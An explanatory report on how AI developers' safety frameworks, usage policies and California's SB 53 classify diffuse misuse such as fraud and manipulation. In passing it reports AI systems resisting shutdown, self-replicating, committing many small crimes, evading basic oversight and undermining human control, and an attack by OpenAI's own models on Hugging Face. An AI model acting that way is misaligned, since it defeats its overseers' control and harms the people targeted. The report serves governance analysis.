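# Small-Scale AI Misuse in Large Numbers: Why Fraud, Disinformation and Election Interference Fall Under Usage Policies and Not Catastrophic-Risk Frameworks

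## Two ways AI developers handle misuse

Misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is the deliberate use of an AI model to harm other people. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, handle misuse through safety frameworks and usage policies. A safety framework is a developer's published document on how it identifies and limits catastrophic or severe risks from its most capable models, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. A usage policy, also called an acceptable-use policy, is a set of rules on what customers may do with a developer's models. A trust-and-safety team looks for violations and acts on them.

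Fraud, disinformation and election interference mostly fall under usage policies because a single scam or fake article does too little damage to count as a catastrophe. But a model that can write one convincing message can write a hundred thousand, and their combined damage may be very large. Developers and legislators therefore have to decide whether to treat this kind of harm as a catastrophic risk, like biological weapons, or as ordinary misuse, like spam.

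### Diffuse misuse

Diffuse misuse is harm that comes from many separate misuses of AI, each too small to count as a catastrophe. In an investment scam, for example, a swindler uses a chatbot to keep up friendly conversations with dozens of strangers at once and steer them towards a fake trading site. In cloned-voice fraud, a caller takes a short recording of someone's voice from social media, copies it with a speech model and rings that person's parents to beg for money. The operator of a website posing as a local newspaper has a model write hundreds of articles to push a political line or earn advertising money. A man can use an image generator to turn an ordinary photograph of a colleague into a nude and pass it round the office.

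The term "small-scale misuse in large numbers" describes the harm, however many people are behind it. For example, four hundred victims may have lost their savings to four hundred swindlers or to one. A misuse campaign is a series of harmful acts by one actor against many targets for a single purpose. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic's threat-intelligence staff, describes a network of fake dating apps whose operators used the company's model, Claude, to defraud the people who signed up.

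Aggregate harm is the total harm from all such misuses over a stated period. Much of the harm from scams can be measured in money. The harm from sexualised images has no such unit, and counting pictures or victims leaves out how badly each victim suffered. The harm from fake news sites is even harder to measure, because an article may do no measurable harm to any single reader. Any damage may show only across a whole population, as a change in what people believe or whom they trust.

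### What a safety framework does

The first version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect on 19 September 2023, and OpenAI published its own, the Preparedness Framework, that December. Both companies expected more powerful models to bring new dangers and wanted a procedure for judging those dangers as the models improved.

The procedure begins with a threat model, an account of a specific way an AI model might lead to disaster. One threat model in the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 concerns people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make and use a chemical or biological weapon. The worry is that a model could supply the expertise they lack. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much more a person can do with the model than without it.

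The developer uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, a level of model ability that triggers required safeguards. In this case, a model reaches the threshold if it can significantly help people of that background obtain and deploy a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. A model can reach the threshold even if nobody has tried to build a weapon with it, and the developer can test for the ability before any customer has access.

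A model that reaches the threshold needs stronger protection. For the weapons case, Anthropic lists classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Trusted users can be exempted from them. The company also pays outsiders to find ways around the safeguards, and it maintains security controls because a thief who copied the model could run it without any safeguards.

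The last step is the release decision, where practice has varied. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, written ahead of the Paris AI summit of February 2025, describes a scorecard that rated each model's risk before and after safeguards were applied. OpenAI could release a model only if its score after safeguards was "medium" or below, and could continue developing it only if that score was "high" or below. Anthropic similarly promised in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) not to train or deploy a model without safeguards that kept risks below acceptable levels.

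Anthropic's current policy is looser on this point. The company now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to alone. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers might set the pace. Instead of following a fixed rule, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, in which it describes the dangers and safeguards and explains whether it believes a model's benefits justify the risks.

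A developer can also hold models back when no framework obliges it to. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks a pause appropriate. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Such a pause affects every customer, including those who would have used the models for honest work.

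### What a usage policy does

Usage policies are older than catastrophic-risk frameworks, and developers had diffuse misuse in mind from the start. When OpenAI (2020) first sold access to its language models over the internet, it promised to cut off customers who used them for harassment, spam, intentional deception or astroturfing (faking grassroots support). The company said that being able to cut off customers was one reason it sold access. It had worried that people would use an earlier model, GPT-2, for disinformation, and it recognized that a developer cannot take back a model it has released openly. That limit still applies to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run outside the developer's control.

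Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is a current example. The company revised it effective 12 November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI* (2026). The policy covers all four examples above. It forbids customers to use Anthropic's products for scams and phishing, impersonating real people, running fake media outlets or creating intimate images of people without their consent. It also prohibits false information about voting procedures and deceptive attempts to suppress turnout.

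Most of these rules apply regardless of the size of the harm. A customer who has Claude write one phishing email breaks the policy, and so does a customer who asks for a million. It also matters little whether the model gave any uplift, since the rule applies equally to a scammer who could have written the email without help.

Post-deployment monitoring means watching how a released model is used in order to find and stop misuse. At Anthropic, a Safeguards Team monitors how customers use the models, and automatic filters block some outputs as the model produces them. If the team suspects a violation, it may warn the customer or slow, limit, suspend or end their access.

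In a case from June 2026, OpenAI (2026) found a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably in China, whose operators posed as Americans and generated social-media posts against data centres in the United States. This was an influence operation, a coordinated and usually covert effort to sway public opinion. OpenAI does not offer its models in China, so the operators had disguised their location. The company banned the accounts.

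Published cases of this kind show how enforcement works but give little idea of how common misuse is. Anthropic reported on activity it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including scams and influence operations, but said it had chosen the most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones. Such reports also leave out any misuse that the developer never detected.

### How the instruments overlap

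OpenAI and Anthropic themselves separate frontier or catastrophic risks from other risks. OpenAI's update for the Paris summit listed its Preparedness Framework under "frontier risk" and presented usage policies and post-deployment monitoring as protection against "non-frontier risks". In 2024 Anthropic stated that its scaling policy focused on catastrophic risks and that its Usage Policy contained the rules against misinformation and fraud. The 2026 version of the scaling policy states more briefly that the Usage Policy and the company's research on societal impacts address "other concerns".

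The two approaches share some safeguards. OpenAI listed usage policies, monitoring and enforcement among its safeguards against frontier risks. Anthropic expects a strong argument for safety against chemical and biological weapons to rest partly on detecting Usage Policy violations quickly. A customer who asks for help with a nerve agent breaks the usage policy and also triggers the protections that the catastrophic-risk framework requires.

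Catastrophic misuse therefore falls under both the usage policy and the catastrophic-risk framework, while diffuse misuse generally falls under the usage policy alone. If a developer finds that its new model is unusually good at weapons chemistry, its framework requires it to strengthen its safeguards or explain why the risk is acceptable. A framework with no threshold for winning the trust of lonely people does not require the developer to respond when a model is unusually good at that, though the developer may well do so.

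### One loss, two classifications

Suppose an AI system breaks into an industrial company's computers and destroys property worth $1.2 billion. Suppose also that, over a year, scammers using AI commit 400,000 frauds and take an average of $3,000 from each victim. The frauds cost 400,000 × $3,000 = $1.2 billion, the same as the intrusion.

California's SB 53, a law of September 2025, treats the two losses differently. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and it sets how much harm an event must do to fall within its scope. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property.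 Either harm must arise "from a single incident".

This threshold applies to a single incident, so separate events cannot be added together to meet it. The intrusion exceeds it by $200 million. The average fraud would have to be more than 300,000 times larger to meet it. Even if a court treated everything that one gang did as a single incident, a gang responsible for 10,000 of the frauds would have taken $30 million, or 3 per cent of the required sum. The total number of frauds does not matter either. Ten million separate frauds of the same average size would cost $30 billion, but each would still be far below the threshold.

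*SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, reproduces the full definition. Its opening synopsis, however, omits those few words and shortens the test to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Under that shorter test, the 400,000 frauds would be large enough.

The law limits the kind of conduct that counts as well as the size of the harm. The model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escape the control of its developer or user, or carry out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. The intrusion therefore qualifies if the AI system carried it out without such oversight. If a human hacker directed the system throughout, and it never escaped his control, the same $1.2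 billion of damage would fall outside the definition.

The law expressly counts theft by false pretence, so fraud is not excluded as such. An ordinary AI-assisted scam falls outside this part of the test because a human swindler supervises it. An AI agent, meaning a model connected to tools that carries out tasks of many steps with little human direction, could remove that obstacle by running the frauds unsupervised. It would then matter whether 400,000 thefts by one agent count as one incident or 400,000, and the law does not define "single incident".

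The frauds are still crimes, and the developer can still ban the swindlers' accounts. Equal losses may also cause unequal harm. The intrusion might stop production at a plant that hospitals depend on, while an economy can absorb scattered thefts. But $3,000 may be most of what a victim had, and the industrial company may be insured.

### Three questions

California's figures are one of several ways that developers and legislators draw the line for catastrophic risk. Anthropic declines to adopt any statutory definition in its own policy and uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Even the $1.2 billion intrusion might not qualify under that definition.

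Many small frauds can add up to a large loss, but if that loss is spread over many households, it may still be many small harms rather than a catastrophe. The case for calling small misuses catastrophic when taken together is stronger if they also damage something people share, such as confidence in an election result or in a familiar voice on the telephone.

If the small harms do add up, it is still unclear whether safety frameworks are the right tool. A framework works best where a developer can test for a dangerous ability and restrict it without much loss to honest users. The ability to write a warm, persuasive message to a stranger is useful to both swindlers and charities, and a threshold for it would be hard to set. But trust-and-safety teams enforce usage policies mostly after release, one account at a time, and a banned swindler can open another account or download an open-weight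 model.

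## How company safety frameworks define severe harm

A severity definition sets how many deaths, how much monetary damage or what kind of damage a harm must cause to fall within a framework or law. California's $1 billion figure is one example. Developers have written their own definitions for their safety frameworks, mainly to decide which abilities need a capability threshold.

OpenAI has two such definitions. The older one is in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), which describes how the company manages the most serious risks. The newer one is in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI notes there that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic's scaling policy and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describe severe harm without giving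 figures.

| Document | How large the harm must be | Must one event reach it alone? | Fraud and manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | "the death or grave injury of thousands of people"; in money, "hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage" | No such condition | No category for either |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | "severe harm", including "greater than 50 fatalities" or, in money, "$1 billion of property damages or losses" | Yes, for these figures: "a single incident" | A category for harmful manipulation, none for fraud |
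| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | "the most severe potential harms", for example "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" | No such condition | Left to the Usage Policy and research on societal impacts, which cover "other concerns" |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 (April 2026) | "additional expected harm at severe scale" | No such condition | An exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation, none for fraud |

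### Amounts and incidents

If "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the financial threshold for severe harm 200 times as high as its newer Frontier Governance Framework does. The $1.2 billion intrusion in the earlier example would count as severe harm under the Frontier Governance Framework but fall far below the Preparedness Framework's threshold.

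The 400,000 frauds, which also cost $1.2 billion in total, meet neither document's definition. They don't meet the newer document's because no single fraud costs $1 billion. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not require the deaths or losses to come from one event, one culprit or one year, so the frauds fall short there only because $1.2 billion is too little. It would take about 67 million frauds at $3,000 each to reach $200 billion.

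That sum is hard to apply to aggregate harm because it has no time period, and OpenAI gives no guidance on choosing one. Ten million frauds a year would cost $30 billion a year and reach $200 billion in under seven years. Losses of $1.2 billion a year would reach the same total after 167 years, but hardly anyone would call that a catastrophe.

OpenAI says it set the bar high so that the most severe risks would get proportionate attention, and that its other safety measures deal with many lesser harms. On the web page introducing its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The lower figures therefore add a legal layer without replacing the older definition.

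Even in the newer document, the single-incident threshold is only part of the definition. OpenAI introduces the figures with the word "including", and the document's list of systemic risks also contains harmful manipulation, such as influence operations and election interference. OpenAI gives no number of victims or sum of money for that category.

Anthropic's wording leaves more room for judgement. A wave of fraud that made people stop trusting bank transfers might "destabilize" a global system. But the policy's capability thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and the automation of research, and none of them covers a model's ability to commit fraud.

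For new kinds of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic has in mind events at least as bad as COVID-19. Harm spread over many people can still count as one catastrophe if it has a single cause. A pandemic consists of millions of separate illnesses, most of them not catastrophic for anyone except the patient. But one release can start them all, and the disease then spreads without further effort by the attacker. A fraudster, by contrast, has to approach every victim, and each approach gives the victim, a bank or the developer another chance to stop the fraud.

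Google DeepMind's phrase "expected harm at severe scale" is ambiguous about whether many small harms can add up to a severe one. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a 1 per cent chance of losing $100 billion and a certain loss of $1 billion both have an expected harm of $1 billion. Many small frauds could reach a severe scale if the company adds up the expected harm from all misuse of a model, but not if it counts only events that are severe in themselves. The framework's glossary does not define "severe" or give a figure for it.

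### Mass fraud under OpenAI's five criteria

The size of the harm is one of several conditions that OpenAI sets. It makes a capability a "Tracked Category", which it measures for each covered release, if the capability creates a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI drew in part on Meta's Frontier AI Framework for these five criteria. The three Tracked Categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI does not discuss mass fraud, meaning a very large number of AI-assisted scams by many swindlers, but its criteria are worded specifically enough to apply to that case.

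The **plausible** criterion requires a causal pathway by which frontier AI could enable severe harm. In fraud, a model could keep up friendly conversations with more people than a swindler could manage alone, some of them would send money, and other swindlers would copy the method. Mass fraud meets this criterion as a route to large losses, but the severity criterion covers whether those losses could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

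Under OpenAI's **measurable** criterion, the company must be able to run tests that closely track the potential for severe harm. For biological weapons, it tests whether a model can supply sensitive information at five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent. Researchers could devise a similar test for scams, covering how well a model helps choose a target, win trust and request payment. But it is doubtful that mass fraud meets the criterion, because total losses are hard to estimate from a test score. A model that doubled a scammer's success rate might double the losses, or barely change them if banks blocked most of the payments. The total also depends on how many people take up fraud, which a test of the model can't measure.

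The **severe** criterion requires a plausible threat model in which the harm reaches OpenAI's severity definition. Whether mass fraud meets it depends on whether OpenAI adds the frauds together, over what period, and what "economic damage" means. Fraud moves money from a victim to a thief, so the victim loses more than the economy as a whole does. Mass fraud is therefore more likely to meet the criterion if OpenAI counts everything the victims lost.

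The outcome must be **net new**, meaning that people could not bring it about with the tools available in about 2021 and no frontier AI. OpenAI's wording allows an outcome to be new because of its scale, its perpetrator or its cost. Fraud that uses only old tricks may therefore be net new if one person can defraud thousands of people for what it once cost to send a few letters.

Because OpenAI measures net new risk against a 2021 baseline, a scam can still count as net new even if every rival chatbot can now write it equally well. Google DeepMind similarly compares misuse with a world without generative AI. OpenAI considers competitors' models later, when it decides how strong its safeguards must be. It may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk,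 and OpenAI must announce it publicly and remain more protective than the competitor.

The harm must be **instantaneous or irremediable**. Once the outcome occurs, people must feel the severe harm immediately, or the harm must be inevitable because there is no feasible remedy. Of all the criteria, this one most clearly excludes mass fraud, and failing one is enough to keep it off the list. A fraud victim may lose his savings in a minute and never recover them, but it is the total harm that must be severe, and that builds up over months or years, during which banks can delay payments and developers can close accounts.

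OpenAI's requirement that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable can still allow for some slow harms. For example, OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement, where one sign of the highest threshold is a large acceleration of research that lasts for several months. The company calls the risk "potentially irremediable" because people might lose control of the systems involved. By the same reasoning, a gradual loss of trust in elections could qualify if nobody knew how to restore it. OpenAI nevertheless left persuasion out of this version of its framework, saying that persuasion risks did not fit its five criteria but not specifying which ones they failed.

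### Many small harms that OpenAI does count

OpenAI's treatment of cyberattacks is an exception to this pattern. A model reaches the "High" threshold in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by running whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that matter in practice. OpenAI's concern is that such a model could upset the balance between attackers and defenders by "significantly automating and scaling the volume of existing cyberattacks". This is diffuse misuse, because criminals already carry out these kinds of attacks and the danger is that there will be many more of them.

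OpenAI considers the risk of a single disaster only at its higher threshold, "Critical". A model reaches this threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. One risk is that a single actor could use such a model to hack military or industrial systems and cause a catastrophe.

These two thresholds may explain why OpenAI's framework covers a growing volume of ordinary cyberattacks even though its criteria seem to exclude mass fraud. OpenAI applies the criteria to a whole area of ability. Cybersecurity qualifies because of the possible disaster at its higher threshold, and once it is a Tracked Category, OpenAI can set a lower threshold for more gradual damage. Fraud has no equally obvious single disaster that would make it qualify. The biological category is similar, since the danger at its High threshold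 is that terror attacks become more likely and more frequent, although any one of them could be grave.

Classification as High has practical consequences. OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse in place before it releases the model outside the company, and its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, judges whether they reduce the risk enough. The safeguards that OpenAI lists as examples would be familiar to any trust-and-safety team:

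- monitoring harmful requests and patterns across many users
- banning customers who break the usage policy
- checking identities so that banned customers cannot return in large numbers

OpenAI's framework requires the company to find such measures sufficient against cyberattacks before release. It sets no comparable condition for fraud, even where the company uses the same measures to prevent fraud.

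OpenAI also adds up small crimes in one of its Research Categories, areas it studies that do not yet meet the five criteria. This category, "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation", covers a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire the resources to keep going. OpenAI's description includes the ability to commit "illegal activities that collectively constitute causing severe harm", whether on instructions or on the model's own initiative. Because of the word "collectively", no single crime has to be severe. An AI agent that supported itself through thousands of small frauds could fit the description, but four hundred people using a chatbot to commit the same frauds would not. OpenAI says this area could become a Tracked Category, but it has set no threshold for it in version 2.

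OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework keeps the wording on the volume of cyberattacks. Its middle tier for cyber offence gives the ability to "automate and scale the volume of existing cyberattacks" as an example and refers to uplift for small organisations. The framework therefore includes a risk made up of many incidents, although it sets its figures for a single incident.

### Revisions in 2026

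OpenAI announced further changes to its Preparedness Framework in August 2026. It was responding to an attack by its own models on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and to early signs that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the Critical cyber threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) calls the changes a rewrite in its headline, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) more cautiously promises to "evolve" the framework.

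Diffuse misuse mostly begins after release, but the changes concern how models behave and are contained during training and testing. For instance, OpenAI isolated risky workloads from the internet and extended automatic monitoring to more of its training. The announcement does not include a new definition of severity or mention fraud or persuasion.

OpenAI kept using the existing thresholds. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 5 November, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the company gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, and released it to a small group of vetted customers. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, was rated High. Later that month, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's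 safeguards from training to public release. Version 2 still appears to be the latest numbered version of the Preparedness Framework, and its severity definition is the one to use until OpenAI publishes another.

Anthropic has revised its policy more often, with four updates between its February 2026 rewrite and version 3.4 in July. The changes Anthropic lists for the first three updates include a clearer threshold for automated AI research, a revised threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, and more outside review of its Risk Reports. None of these changes extends the policy to fraud or disinformation.

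### Google DeepMind's lower tier

Google DeepMind's main thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, mark the point at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In version 3.1 of its framework, published on 17 April 2026, the company added Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is "significant but not severe".

There are two of these levels so far. One concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches this level if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to create a material risk of attacks that do significant harm. The other concerns models that escape human control. A model reaches this level if it can understand its situation and get around basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control.

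When a model reaches a Tracked Capability Level, Google DeepMind assesses the risk that remains after safeguards and releases the model only if it finds that risk acceptable. This response is meant to be proportionate to the smaller harm at this level. For a Critical Capability Level, the company also requires a safety case, a reasoned argument that the safeguards have reduced severe risks to an acceptable level.

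A staff member at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, welcomed the new tier in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* because it makes the company act before a risk becomes severe. But they objected that the two weapons thresholds differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", and that Google DeepMind does not explain the difference in practice. The objection would be stronger for fraud, because most people can recognise a chemical attack as significant even without a numerical definition, but they may reasonably disagree about whether a year of scattered $3,000 losses is significant.

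Google DeepMind has set no Tracked Capability Level for cyberattacks, manipulation or fraud. Its only threshold for manipulation is a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation, which it calls exploratory. A model whose manipulative abilities could do significant but not severe harm would fall below that threshold.

Under its framework, Google DeepMind deems the risk from models that reach no threshold acceptable, reasoning that they should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to significant or severe harm. That inference is sound for weapons, where the company has tested for the relevant ability, but weaker for fraud, for which the framework has no threshold. Google's other safety practices still apply to these models and cover risks outside the framework.

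Google DeepMind says it may add Tracked Capability Levels for other risks as its threat modelling develops. Lowering the severity threshold would not be enough to cover fraud, because a single $3,000 loss is neither severe nor significant compared with a weapons attack. The company would also have to decide which losses to add together, and over what period.

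## Persuasion as a test case: added, removed and partly restored

OpenAI listed persuasion among its catastrophic risks in 2023 and dropped it in 2025. Google DeepMind then added a related risk, harmful manipulation, to its own framework, and OpenAI listed harmful manipulation in its second framework in 2026. Persuasion matters in many kinds of diffuse misuse, since romance scams, fake news sites and covert political campaigns all depend on convincing people.

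### OpenAI's persuasion levels of 2023

OpenAI (2023) first published the Preparedness Framework on 18 December, as a beta version. It tracked cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, model autonomy and persuasion. OpenAI chose these four as a minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. Persuasion meant convincing people to change their beliefs or act on them, through fixed content or live conversation. OpenAI defined four levels of risk.

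| Level | How persuasive the model's content is | Danger OpenAI expected |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article | Negligible, because such articles are already common |
| Medium | Like typical human writing, such as an op-ed in a reputable newspaper, or a conversation with an ordinary person | Significant help for biased journalism, get-out-the-vote campaigns, typical scams and targeted phishing |
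| High | Like "a country-wide change agent" | Dramatic effects on elections |
| Critical | Able to make almost anyone act on a belief that goes against their own interest | A weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

OpenAI considered scale from the start. It argued that strong persuasion is rare because it takes a lot of human effort, whereas a model could produce any content up to its own level at almost no cost. It compared a model rated medium to a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce. But the levels depend only on how persuasive the content is, not on how many people see it.

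Suppose a canvasser changes one vote in every hundred conversations, or 10 votes after talking to 1,000 people. A model that is no more persuasive but talks to a million people would change 10,000 votes, which is enough to decide some elections, yet it would rate only medium. The real effect would be smaller if few voters were willing to talk to a chatbot, or if the other side used one too.

OpenAI considered models with a medium score safe enough to release, and the medium level included typical scams. The persuasion category could therefore have blocked the release of an extraordinarily persuasive model, but not of one that only helped ordinary swindlers write better messages.

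OpenAI's researchers would rate a model before safeguards by tuning it for a particular misuse and writing prompts designed for that misuse, so that the score reflected the worst case they knew of. They would repeat the tests at least every time effective compute (a measure of the computing power and efficiency behind a model) more than doubled. The persuasion score also took into account tests of deception and of social engineering (tricking people into giving up secrets or access).

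Researchers can test for the medium level fairly easily by giving some people an op-ed and others an article by the model, then comparing how far each group changes its mind. The high level is much harder to test because OpenAI did not explain what a country-wide change agent was, and no experiment on a few thousand volunteers could show that a model would have the same effect on a country. The company called its thresholds speculative. The boundary between medium and high was therefore poorly defined, although OpenAI used it to decide whether it could release a model.

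OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company had published its findings for the releases of GPT-4o, o1, Operator, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5. If OpenAI followed its own rule, none of them scored above medium for persuasion once safeguards were in place.

### The removal in April 2025

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework dropped persuasion. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company would stop assessing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people. OpenAI said it would continue to study its models' persuasive abilities, but a persuasion score could no longer stop a release.

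OpenAI's reasons were that persuasion risks did not fit its five criteria, though it never said which ones they failed, and that many of these risks needed solutions at a "systemic or societal level". It said it would handle them through other rules and by investigating misuse.

A safety researcher outside OpenAI, who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously, defended the removal, arguing that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and less clearly defined than weapons or cyberattacks. The old high level for persuasion was vague, which supports his argument. But in the same version of the framework that removed persuasion, OpenAI introduced Research Categories, partly for abilities it could not yet measure rigorously. It moved nuclear and radiological capabilities into these categories but did not include persuasion. The difficulty of measuring persuasion may therefore explain why it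 stopped being a Tracked Category, but not why OpenAI removed it from the framework entirely.

Parts of the old category remain under other names. OpenAI mentions social engineering in its description of long-range autonomy, and deception in its description of models that undermine their own safeguards. Both categories are Research Categories about what a model might do without human direction or against its developer's controls, so neither covers a swindler who directs a model to deceive someone.

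The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found only one criterion that could technically exclude persuasion, the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He partly accepts the reasoning, since a framework can reasonably leave out a harm that people can deal with after it starts, but he objects that persuasion may prevent them from dealing with it. People a model has convinced may not want to be corrected, and they may include those who could shut the model down. He expects this problem to begin well below the old critical level.

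Mowshowitz's argument is convincing for a future model that is far more persuasive than any human and serves one actor or its own ends. It is weaker for misuse by many separate actors. A fraud victim often realises the truth when the money doesn't come back. Rival swindlers and political campaigns also want people to believe different things, so they are unlikely to make a whole society resist correction. His point that developers need to track dangers long before they become problems is stronger, because that is the purpose of a capability threshold.

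OpenAI's examples of societal solutions were its seat on the steering committee of C2PA, which sets standards for recording where digital content comes from, and its support for state laws on the subject in Florida and California. Such records can help expose a faked photograph, but they do little to protect someone from being persuaded by a chatbot. Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that any societal response could cope with a model at the old critical level.

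OpenAI also promises to contribute to pandemic preparedness and better policies for cyberdefence, yet it still treats biological weapons and cyberattacks as Tracked Categories. The need for public defences is therefore not enough to justify dropping a risk. OpenAI's argument is stronger for ordinary scams, because a bank that delays a suspicious payment can protect the customer whichever model wrote the messages.

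The rules OpenAI pointed to include limits on political campaigning and lobbying, as well as the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave. These rules and misuse investigations can address ordinary campaigns that would never have triggered the old high level. But OpenAI's explanation focuses on political manipulation and does not mention scams, which the 2023 category covered.

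The Model Spec also describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, which may differ from how they actually behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values, including human agency, which means that models should help users make their own decisions. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the company acknowledged that its current models did not yet fully reflect the update. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, with the same "red line" principles.

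Shyam Krishna, who leads AI policy research at RAND Europe, gave Goldman and Kahn a more neutral reading. He suggested that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or cover it in its existing guidelines for developing and using models. OpenAI's own explanation includes both approaches. Krishna added that the persuasive power of AI in politics was "still a contested issue". That uncertainty is a good argument against a strict threshold, but also a reason to keep testing new models.

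Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, was among the harsher critics. She said that OpenAI ignored context, because persuasion might be far more dangerous to children or to people who know little about AI. Her point also counts against the old category, which reserved its critical level for a model that could convince almost anyone, even though a fraudster needs only the few people who are easiest to convince.

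Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights organisation, warned that it would be a troubling trend if companies gave risks a lower priority just as their models came close to posing them. OpenAI's levels were too vague to show whether this had happened with persuasion.

The effect of removing persuasion also depends on how much the framework guarantees for the risks it still covers. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, praises the clearer structure of version 2 but argues that it "isn't much of a commitment", because its sections on safeguards do not specify a level of assurance. On that view, persuasion lost its place in OpenAI's testing programme, but keeping it in the framework would not have provided a firm guarantee of safety.

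### Google DeepMind's harmful-manipulation level

Five months later, on 22 September 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a Google DeepMind Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation. Axios contrasted this with OpenAI's removal of persuasion earlier that year (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*).

The definition is a single long sentence, which Google DeepMind kept unchanged in April 2026. Each part of it limits which models reach the level:

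- The model "possesses manipulative capabilities" of sufficient strength, whether or not anyone has misused them.
- It can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior". The effect has to be reliable and large, though the definition gives no percentage. A model that changed people's answers to a questionnaire but not what they did would fall short.
- It can do so "in identified high stakes contexts". The definition does not list these contexts, but an election or a decision about someone's life savings would be an obvious candidate.
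- The change happens "over the course of interactions with the model". Read literally, this leaves out people who see a fake article but never talk to the model that wrote it. OpenAI's 2023 category covered both.
- The result is "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

A romance scam in which a chatbot talks to the victims fits this definition better than a fake local newspaper does. But even the scam would count only if the model were unusually manipulative and Google DeepMind judged the expected harm severe. The company calls the level exploratory because research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage.

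Google DeepMind does have a way to test for manipulation. A representative told Axios that its new evaluations included studies with human participants. In a post of 26 March, Google DeepMind (2026) described a study design in which researchers first record participants' views on a subject, then randomly assign them to one of three groups. One is a non-AI comparison group, one interacts with an AI model explicitly instructed to steer people, and one interacts with a model that has no such instructions. Researchers then measure the participants' attitudes again and observe their behaviour. The company examines how well manipulation works and how readily the model attempts it.

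If a model reached the manipulation level, Google DeepMind would have to prepare a safety case and judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing the model outside the company. Its framework also recommends how well developers should protect such a model against theft. In September 2025 it recommended security level 2. The current version recommends "2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

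Google DeepMind says it does not recommend more expensive security because harm from manipulation would develop more slowly than some other harms, and because society has workable defences against it. The company does not name these defences, but fact-checking and public warnings would be examples. It recommends the same security level for its weapons and cyberattack thresholds, so the concession for manipulation makes little practical difference.

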